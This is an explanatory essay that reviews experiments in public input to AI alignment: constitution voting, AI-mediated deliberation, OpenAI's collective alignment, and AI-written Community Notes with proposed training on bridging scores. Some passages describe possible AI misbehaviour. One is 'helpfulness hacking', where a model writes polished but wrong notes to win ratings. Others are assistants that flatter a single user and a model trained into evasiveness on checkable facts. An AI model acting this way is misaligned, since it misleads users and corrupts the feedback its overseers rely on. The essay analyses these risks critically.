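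Participants mostly agreed. On the median statement, the split was equivalent to a vote of about 88% to 12% with nobody passing. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of common ground that could help public input bridge partisan divides. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of the PRISM dataset, concludes that developers' pursuit of a single aligned model rests on an "illusion of consensus". The two findings are compatible, because people can agree that an AI should be unbiased but disagree about whether a particular answer is. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also asking participants to judge specific cases.

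The team next trained two models that differed only in their constitution. Both models used the same human comparisons for helpfulness, the same prompts and the same random seeds. In the table, higher scores are better.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
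| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The only notable difference is in harmlessness, where paid raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution. A gap of 22 Elo points corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons, and it was barely significant. (The paper's own table labels this measure "harmfulness", but the text treats it as harmlessness.)

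The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The improvement was relatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. However, the team trained only one model on each constitution, so the nine results are not independent. The public model may have scored better partly because it was more likely to decline to answer, which is the right response to such questions.

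It did decline to answer more often on a test of political opinions. As a result, its answers matched the views of every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the other model's. The process may still have worked, because participants had asked for an impartial assistant, and someone can hold strong political opinions without wanting a chatbot to share them.

On factual controversies, the public model could be more forthcoming. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Two team members read both constitutions and wrote such prompts to look for differences, so the examples do not show how often the models differ.

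None of these tests directly measured how well the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows specific principles in its constitution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for better measures. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, such as being as helpful as possible and avoiding harm, and did not ask end users to judge the finished models. The experiment is good evidence that a model can be trained on public principles instead of a company's without becoming noticeably less capable, but much weaker evidence that the model behaves as the participants wanted.

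### The forerunner of the Habermas Machine

Participants in the Anthropic trial voted on each other's statements but did not discuss them. Small groups can discuss an issue properly, but this is hard to do with many people. DeepMind's researchers tried to ease this trade-off by having a model mediate.

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) worked with 3,211 people in the UK, in groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, then drafted 16 possible consensus statements.

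To choose among the drafts, the team trained a personal reward model on comparisons derived from participants' ratings. Given the question, one person's written opinion and a draft, the model predicts how strongly that person would agree with the draft. Because the opinion is part of the input, one network can serve everyone, including people who have never rated anything.

A welfare function then combined the predicted scores $u_1, \dots, u_n$ into one number:

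$$W_\alpha = \Big(\big(u_1^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}\big)/n\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The parameter α controls how much inequality matters. At α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As α grows, the result approaches the score of the least satisfied person, so choosing the highest-scoring draft approaches maximin.

The choice of welfare function did not reliably change how much participants agreed with the statements, either on average or among the strongest dissenters. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the drafts chosen by averaging already took both majority and minority views into account.

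Participants preferred the selected statements to those from a model without this training more than 70% of the time. They also preferred the best of three selected statements to the best opinion by another group member 65% of the time, though group members had not written their opinions as compromises. When a group was divided on a question, all its members agreed with a selected statement 41% of the time.

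The statements reflected what each group had written. When the team secretly left some people's opinions out of the input, those people agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same.

A statement can win approval without adopting everyone's position. In one group, two people thought speed limits were mostly fine and a third wanted them lowered to reduce pollution and deaths. The model's statement described the current limits as appropriate and recommended better enforcement and public education about pollution. It reflected the third person's reasons but left out the proposal to lower the limits. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could misrepresent the minority by presenting such a statement as unanimous.

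### The Habermas Machine

The full system adds a second round, in which group members privately criticise the statement they chose and the model drafts a revision. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

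The team also replaced the welfare function with a vote. The reward model predicted how each person would rank 16 drafts, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picked the winner. The method starts from the majority preference on each pair of drafts. If the majorities form a cycle, it compares chains of victories, and a chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. In the earlier majority cycle, A's strongest chain to either rival has a strength of 65 and the chains back to A only 60, so A wins, whereas the Borda count chose B. The Schulze method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model writes all the drafts.

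According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), adding up scores assumes, questionably, that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, and it may reward those who exaggerate. Rankings avoid both problems. The paper reports that the simulated election contributed more to participants' approval than any other part of the system. Participants then vote on several of the election's winners themselves, so its predictions do not bind them.

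To compare the system with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the team corrected for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions. The machine's advantage was modest, the human mediators were amateurs, and the comparison did not include a round of criticism.

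Criticism improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the original 64–68% of the time. They might have done so only because they had put effort into criticising the original, so the team ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the criticisms. Participants ranked the revisions that used their criticisms higher.

### Changes in participants' views

Tessler and colleagues measured how united a group was by the gap between the share of members who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed. After mediation, this gap grew by about 8 percentage points on average. One member of a five-person group switching sides changes the gap by 40 points, so the average effect equals one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups did not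 become more united. Groups also converged when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that private mediation brings people together whether the mediator is a human or an AI.

Majorities gained support somewhat more often than minorities, growing in 29–32% of discussions compared with 20–26%. The statements still reflected minority opinions at least in proportion to the minority's size. The team placed each text on a numerical scale from disagreement to agreement and estimated how much each side's opinions had influenced the statements. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

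The team then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, small groups discussed the same nine questions. The table shows the percentage who supported each of the five positions that became more popular.

| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60 | 75 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39 | 51 |
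| Encourage national pride | 42 | 57 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77 | 85 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75 | 80 |

Views on Brexit did not change. The evidence is strongest for the first two positions, and all of these comparisons were exploratory. The assembly had no comparison group without mediation, so some people may have changed their minds just from thinking about the questions.

If every group moves in the same direction, the model could be steering them. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups shifted more when the machine's statements leaned towards one side, and found no significant relationship. This test measured which side a statement took but not how persuasive it was. The team measured views straight after the sessions, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted.

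The system does not check facts, and the assembly heard no expert testimony, so if participants are misinformed, the statement may be wrong too. Tessler and colleagues reply that other democratic processes share this weakness, and that in practice the system should be part of a larger process with carefully selected participants. They also accept that private mediation loses the personal contact of a face-to-face meeting. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support this human side of deliberation.

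The participants discussed public policy, not the behaviour of AI systems, and neither DeepMind project trained an assistant on the statements they endorsed. A developer could use the method to write a constitution, but the target would again be approval, and people can easily endorse vague statements that give a model little guidance.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI asked people to judge specific responses rather than write principles. In February 2025, it described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people had reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. It published a fuller trial that August. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language.

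Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from a model. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, three of which OpenAI had generated to represent different opinions about how to answer. They also explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good response.

OpenAI then had a version of GPT-5 rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

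The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it appears. GPT-5 had already been trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings might have matched the participants' even without the document. Having GPT-5 rank the responses without the Model Spec would separate the document's effect from that of the earlier training. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced the rankings and that a different model might interpret the rules differently.

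OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model suggested changes to the text and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed subtler points, such as how participants wanted the model to handle indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have read a much larger group's responses. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals.

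Staff then decided which proposals to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the old and new wording of one accepted change, which clarified an existing rule. The Model Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new version allows such content for "an unspecified or broad audience", and adds that this applies to any topic, politician or party.

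OpenAI did not immediately adopt two popular proposals. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI agreed to in principle but postponed until it had better safeguards. Less than two months later, chief executive Sam Altman announced that verified adults would soon be able to generate erotica with ChatGPT, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*. Altman presented the decision as treating adults like adults, so it is unclear whether the trial influenced it.

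LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) points out that OpenAI kept the final decision. OpenAI also says it is less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority.

OpenAI argues in its defence that people judged each response in isolation and could not take account of wider risks. This is reasonable for political persuasion, because one tailored message may be harmless while millions of them could distort an election. But it is also a reason to improve the question, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* recommends telling participants about the trade-offs and asking about the values directly. OpenAI could explain the risk of political targeting to the same participants and ask whether they still want the change. OpenAI accepts that future trials should give people more context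 and more time to deliberate.

### Developments in 2026

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds clear evidence that major developers have explored public participation in setting model behaviour, but little sign that they have meaningfully adopted it. The obstacles it lists include biased selection of participants, frequent shifts in public opinion and the difficulty of combining views on polarising issues. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as something the company is still investing in.

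A constitution that the public writes only once does not reflect later changes in opinion. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes, as a starting point for discussion, a process for continually revising the constitutions of models under national control.

Participants may also want a say in more than a list of principles. In a workshop described in *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), participants designed ways to influence a model while using it. One design let users mark whether the model had misunderstood them, and another prompted them to consider whether the model was likely to be useful for the task.

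*The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns the design of public space, tested a trained model with the people who had helped to shape it. Workshop participants developed the criteria for judging its output, and the researchers then trained a model with DPO. Most participants modestly preferred its output to the original model's, but two people who had joined after the workshops showed no clear preference. The paper suggests that helping to develop the criteria affects how people perceive the improvement. Two people are too few to establish this, but if it is true, participants' satisfaction is a poor guide to how the much larger public that took no part will see a model.

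## Field evidence from Community Notes

In the public trials, people judged principles and sample texts at a developer's invitation. Contributors to Community Notes rate one another's corrections to posts on X every day, and X applies bridging to those ratings to decide which notes the public sees. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, which makes the programme the largest live test of community approval as a target for AI writing. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that several studies found that a note reduces resharing of a misleading post by 45–62%.

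### How X scores a note

Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X then fits one statistical model to all the ratings. The model predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean and $i_u$ is the rater's tendency to be generous or harsh. X wants to estimate the note score, $i_n$. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, $f_u$, by the note's viewpoint, $f_n$. It is positive when the two have the same sign, so the model predicts higher ratings for notes that lean the rater's way, and this agreement adds little to the note score. The model infers the viewpoints from which raters agreed with each other in the past, without being given labels for which side a rater is on.

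Suppose 16 people rate two notes. Twelve have a viewpoint of +1 and four have −1. The overall mean is 0.2, and nobody is especially generous or harsh.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 raters with viewpoint +1 | 12 helpful | 6 helpful, 6 somewhat helpful |
| 4 raters with viewpoint −1 | 4 not helpful | 2 helpful, 2 somewhat helpful |
| Average rating | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Note viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
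| Note score | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The note score is the rating the model predicts a neutral rater would give, minus the overall mean. One side rates note A 1 and the other rates it 0, so a neutral rater, halfway between them, would give it 0.5. Subtracting the mean of 0.2 leaves a score of 0.3. A note appears publicly only if its score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some further conditions. Note A's score is too low, and its viewpoint is outside that range.

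Note A had a high average only because more supporters than opponents rated it. With eight raters from each side, it would average 0.5 and still score 0.30, as would a note that all 16 people called somewhat helpful. The note score therefore corrects for uneven turnout but does not penalise division between the sides, which the limit on viewpoint does. The Borda score also favours broadly acceptable responses, but it does not correct for uneven turnout.

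X adds penalties that pull all these numbers towards zero, and the penalty on note scores is five times the one on viewpoints. Laprevotte shows that this works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero to every note. If a note's real ratings average 0.55 more than the rest of the formula predicts, its score is 0.29 after 10 ratings and reaches 0.40 only after 24. A "helpful" rating can even lower a borderline note's score. If the rest of the formula already predicted 0.7 from a sympathetic rater, a "helpful" rating exceeds that prediction by only 0.3, which is below the 0.40 threshold and pulls the note down.

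X publishes only about 9% of notes. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that passed X's main tests except the one on score. A third of them would have passed that test too if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had, but often those ratings never arrived.

### The proposal to train on the bridging score

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed that AI systems should write notes alongside people while people keep sole control of the ratings. The team, which included members of X's Community Notes staff, also introduced reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), which would train the AI on those ratings in three steps:

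1. Train a reward model to predict how various kinds of rater would rate a note.
2. Combine the predicted ratings into the note score that the bridging formula would give.
3. Use that score as the reward for training the language model.

A reward equal to the average rating would treat notes A and B as equally good, whereas RLCF would favour B. Because the ratings are predictions, the developer can also simulate a panel with equal numbers from each side instead of relying on whoever chose to rate the notes. On an evenly split panel, however, the note score is the average rating minus a constant, so the developer would need to add the limit on viewpoint, or some other penalty, to make divisive notes score lower.

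Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximise the predicted score would settle on a safe, bland style. They suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or framing.

*Scaling Human Judgment* proposes RLCF but does not test it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports an experiment with a different method, also called RLCF. Its signal is how often scientists cite a paper, which measures popularity rather than agreement between opposing groups, so the experiment does not test the proposed method.

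### AI and human notes on the same posts

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) is the most careful comparison of AI and human writers. From November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X. One commercial model, Grok-4-fast, searched for evidence, and another, GPT-5-mini, decided whether a post needed a note and wrote the note. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these with the 1,332 notes people wrote on the same posts.

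The AI did worse by X's own verdicts, with 13% of its notes shown compared with 18% of the human ones. But AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings, a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes. Having fewer ratings lowers a note's score under X's formula.

Li and Bakker therefore looked at the ratings themselves. They sorted raters by the viewpoints in X's model, which correspond closely to the political left and right. The table gives the average percentage of raters who called a note helpful.

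| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6 | 68.1 |
| Neutral | 89.6 | 76.8 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1 | 67.5 |

AI notes scored higher in all three groups, but their lead among right-leaning raters is less secure than the table suggests. When Li and Bakker modelled individual ratings and allowed for differences between notes and between raters, the AI advantage was about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The smaller figure matters more because Community Notes depends on agreement between the sides.

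A stricter test used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and recalculated the scores from those. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Among people who had rated both an AI and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the rest. So the AI notes' advantage is real but small. It was largest for health claims and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and close to zero for posts about AI-generated content.

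*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) found a much bigger gap between AI and human notes across the whole programme. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. These figures compare notes on different posts. X also showed 18% of human notes on the posts that Li and Bakker's writer chose, so a large part of Purnell's gap could come from AI writers working on posts where notes are more likely to be shown.

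Neither comparison tests RLCF, because Li and Bakker prompted their models instead of training them on ratings. This means a model can already write notes that score well under bridging without training on community ratings.

### Notes that Grok rewrites in response to feedback

Since February 2026, X has also run collaborative notes. When an experienced contributor flags a post, X's model Grok drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions up to 5 May, on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

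The last version of a note scored significantly higher than the first. Grok acted on 38% of suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1% of those that expressed a personal value judgement. Suggestions from raters with extreme viewpoints were associated with smaller improvements.

Feedback probably helped, but the gain in scores may overstate how much. X replaces badly rated drafts more readily, and a draft that got unlucky ratings would tend to score better next time even if nobody had improved it. The raters also changed between versions, since only 41% of those who rated a first version also rated the second.

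Even so, just 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. A shortage of ratings explains at least part of this gap. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, but a note effectively needs ten ratings to appear, and each new version starts again from zero. Three quarters of the posts had no other proposed note, so they may also have been harder or less visible. People's feedback changed the text of particular notes but did not train the model that wrote them.

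### X's own AI writer

In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the Community Writer, an AI note writer that their team at X trained on community data and released as open-source software. Between 2 and 29 June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed, while its notes received only 22% of raters' ratings. Its proposed notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be shown as everyone else's.

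Half of all published notes is a remarkable share for one system. The question for RLCF is how much of it came from training on community feedback, and the Community Writer uses past approval in almost everything it does:

- One model picks out posts on which a note is likely to succeed.
- Two language models write drafts. One is the general-purpose Grok 4.20, and the other is CN Grok, which X trained further on what people had found helpful.
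- Each writes up to three drafts, and a model that predicts approval picks the best one. This is best-of-n with n = 3.
- Several filters reject drafts that raters would probably dislike.
- After publication, another model watches the ratings and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

Any of these could explain the success. Picking posts well raises the share of notes that X shows, and deleting notes early saves ratings, whichever model writes them.

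X could estimate the effect of training by comparing the two models' notes on the same post. When both models produced an acceptable note, the Community Writer submitted CN Grok's, and on a random 10% of posts it could also submit Grok 4.20's. Miller and colleagues report no result from this comparison. It would not isolate the effect of training perfectly, because the two models use different prompts and the filters have already removed each model's weaker drafts.

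No published result isolates the effect of training on community feedback. It is also unclear whether CN Grok is an example of RLCF as Li and colleagues proposed it, because Miller and colleagues write that training used information about what people had found helpful but do not specify that the reward was a bridging score. Tang, whose broader argument comes next, recalls the people who run Community Notes saying that the signal is very useful for training Grok, but this is a secondhand remark rather than a measurement.

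A convincing test would compare the same model with and without the community training, using the same prompt and filters. It would assign posts to the two versions at random, count approvals, and have independent experts check the notes for accuracy.

### Tang's case for wider use

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, wants to extend the approach well beyond notes. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, Tang (2025) argues that a few companies now decide what counts as good behaviour for AI systems that billions of people use, and that this repeats a mistake of social media. Central moderation teams wrote global rules that could not fit every society. Community Notes gave users part of that power, in a form that outsiders can inspect.

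Tang proposes AI assistants tuned to particular communities and trained with RLCF to give answers that people with opposing views find reasonable. On environmental policy, for example, some people speak of climate justice and others of a biblical duty to care for creation. A model could learn to write about their common concern in terms meaningful to both. Tang contrasts this with assistants designed to serve a single user, which companies have a commercial reason to make flattering, and argues that such flattery divides people.

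This last point is the strongest part of the case for bridging. An answer that only flatters one side would score badly under bridging but well under ordinary user ratings. But bridging protects against flattery only when an issue has two sides and the raters include both. It helps little when someone asks for a verdict on their own short story or their quarrel with a sister.

Tang's evidence comes from Taiwan, which had a flood of fraudulent AI-generated advertisements in 2024. The government texted 200,000 randomly selected people, and 447 of them, chosen to mirror the population, deliberated in groups of ten. Parliament unanimously passed new laws within months, and Tang reports that the advertisements were gone by 2025. This is a good argument for asking the public, but it isn't evidence for RLCF, since the citizens talked to each other and nobody trained a model on their ratings.

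Evidence from notes is also hard to apply to assistants. A note is a few sentences about one public post, usually on a factual claim that a rater can look up, while much of what people ask an assistant is private, long or a matter of taste. X's main model also places every rater on a single scale between two viewpoints, so, as in Anthropic's public trial, a minority spread across both sides gets no special protection.

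### Whether approved notes are accurate

If raters can recognise accuracy, training for their approval should produce accurate notes. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that 97% of sampled notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. This is impressive, especially on a divisive subject, but people wrote those notes before AI writers joined the programme, and vaccines have plenty of authoritative sources.

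*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports less encouraging results. An automated checker built on a language model disputed the accuracy of 14% of the health notes that people had rated helpful. A closer look at 89 relevant but apparently incorrect notes found claims that the cited source did not support, distorted readings of sources, and overstated conclusions. The paper suggests that raters often reward fluent writing over rigour. The checker also makes mistakes, so 14% is not an error rate for Community Notes. But these are the kinds of error that a busy volunteer would miss, because finding them requires reading the source.

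Raters do catch cruder mistakes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that said Donald Trump's presidency ended in January 2021, although he was serving a second term when the note was written. Raters kept it from appearing. They also never approved an AI note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017, but screenshots of the draft spread anyway and a US senator repeated the claim.

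Training could weaken the link between approval and accuracy. A model that optimises for ratings may learn to write notes that are polished, neutral in tone and wrong, a danger Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking". Earlier experiments with paid raters found something like this after RLHF, though the training had flaws. In Li and Bakker's data, raters tagged AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones. This is mildly reassuring about a prompted model, but it cannot settle the matter for a trained one because raters do not tag errors they fail to notice.

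For the Community Writer, Miller and colleagues report approvals, views and ratings used, none of which is an independent check of accuracy. With half of all published notes at stake, such a check would be more useful than another comparison of approval rates.

### Blandness and the supply of ratings

The warning about bland writing is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. The studies compare how well notes perform and don't measure how much they differ from one another. Raters in Li and Bakker's study found the AI notes less opinionated than human notes, which is good in a correction but might be a fault in an essay. Some pressure towards sameness already exists, since one system writes half of the notes X publishes and selects its drafts using a model that gives opinionated ones lower scores.

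Indicator, a publication about online deception, raised a related concern in May 2026, when it reported that a handful of AI accounts were writing half of the helpful notes, on topics and in languages that reflected how their operators had set them up. Raters can only approve or reject notes that have been submitted. People still cover some of the posts that AI accounts miss. In June, 30% of the posts with a published note had no AI proposal.

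Raters' time is the scarcer resource. In June, 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. AI writers add to the queue, though they may use raters' time more efficiently. Purnell calculates that it took 304 ratings to produce each published AI note and 908 for each human one. Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary.

Volunteers may also lose interest. In a working paper described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou projected participation from the three months before Grok arrived on X. The numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. But three months is a short baseline, and in Purnell's later data the number of human notes held fairly steady while AI notes multiplied.

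Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes that X has already published, counting support and opposition from each side separately. On past data, this rule would have published about 36,000 additional notes. When the rule and X both published a note, the rule would have done so about an hour earlier.

Unlike a fixed training dataset, a live community keeps rating the model's latest output, and fresh judgements are the best-supported remedy for overoptimisation. But an open community can also be manipulated. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress notes they targeted. If ratings also train the model that writes notes, such a group could influence future notes too.

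### Agreement and truth

The forum post *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback* raises the deeper objection that training on a community's approval could teach a model that a claim is true when enough people accept it. Unpopular ideas are sometimes right, and a model trained this way might steer people away from them.

Bridging requires agreement from both sides rather than a simple majority, so the objection needs some adjusting. A claim that one side rejects does not pass, even if most people believe it, and this blocks true claims as well as false ones.

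DiResta (2026) documents such a case in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. During the count in June 2026, an automated news feed updated the candidates in two batches a minute apart. A screenshot taken between them seemed to show that Spencer Pratt, a conservative, had received none of 24,000 new votes. Pratt had received 21,870 in that update, more than either main rival, and the county's records were public. Contributors wrote 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the claim, and 51 of the notes corrected it. X showed none of them. Most had plenty of ratings, but raters on the two sides did not agree.

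This is one case, which DiResta chose because the system failed. DiResta also thinks Community Notes works very well for scams, fake images and other subjects on which no party has a stake. Eight of the 60 notes defended the false rumour, and X showed none of those either. The case is consistent with the good results on accuracy, because nearly all the notes that X publishes can be correct while many correct notes never appear.

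This failure is tolerable for a filter, because the post stays as it was. But an assistant will give some answer when asked whether Pratt got any votes, and its training determines which one. Suppose one side rates the correct answer 1 and the other rates it 0, while both give 0.5 to a vague reply that the count is disputed. On an evenly split panel, the two answers get the same note score, but only the vague one stays within the limit on viewpoint. RLCF would therefore teach the model to be evasive about a number that anyone can look up.

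The forum post suggests getting around this by rewarding habits instead of conclusions. A model would earn reward for pointing out that a claim is controversial and for presenting the other side fairly, whatever it went on to say. A commenter adds that a model could start from what people already agree on, for instance that human extinction would be bad. Both ideas suit questions of value, but on a factual question like the vote count, presenting both sides would itself mislead.

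It would be better to base what a note or answer asserts on the evidence, and to use the community's ratings to choose its context, its tone and sources that each side will trust. In the Los Angeles case, this would not have persuaded everyone, but leaving the number out would no longer have earned a higher reward.
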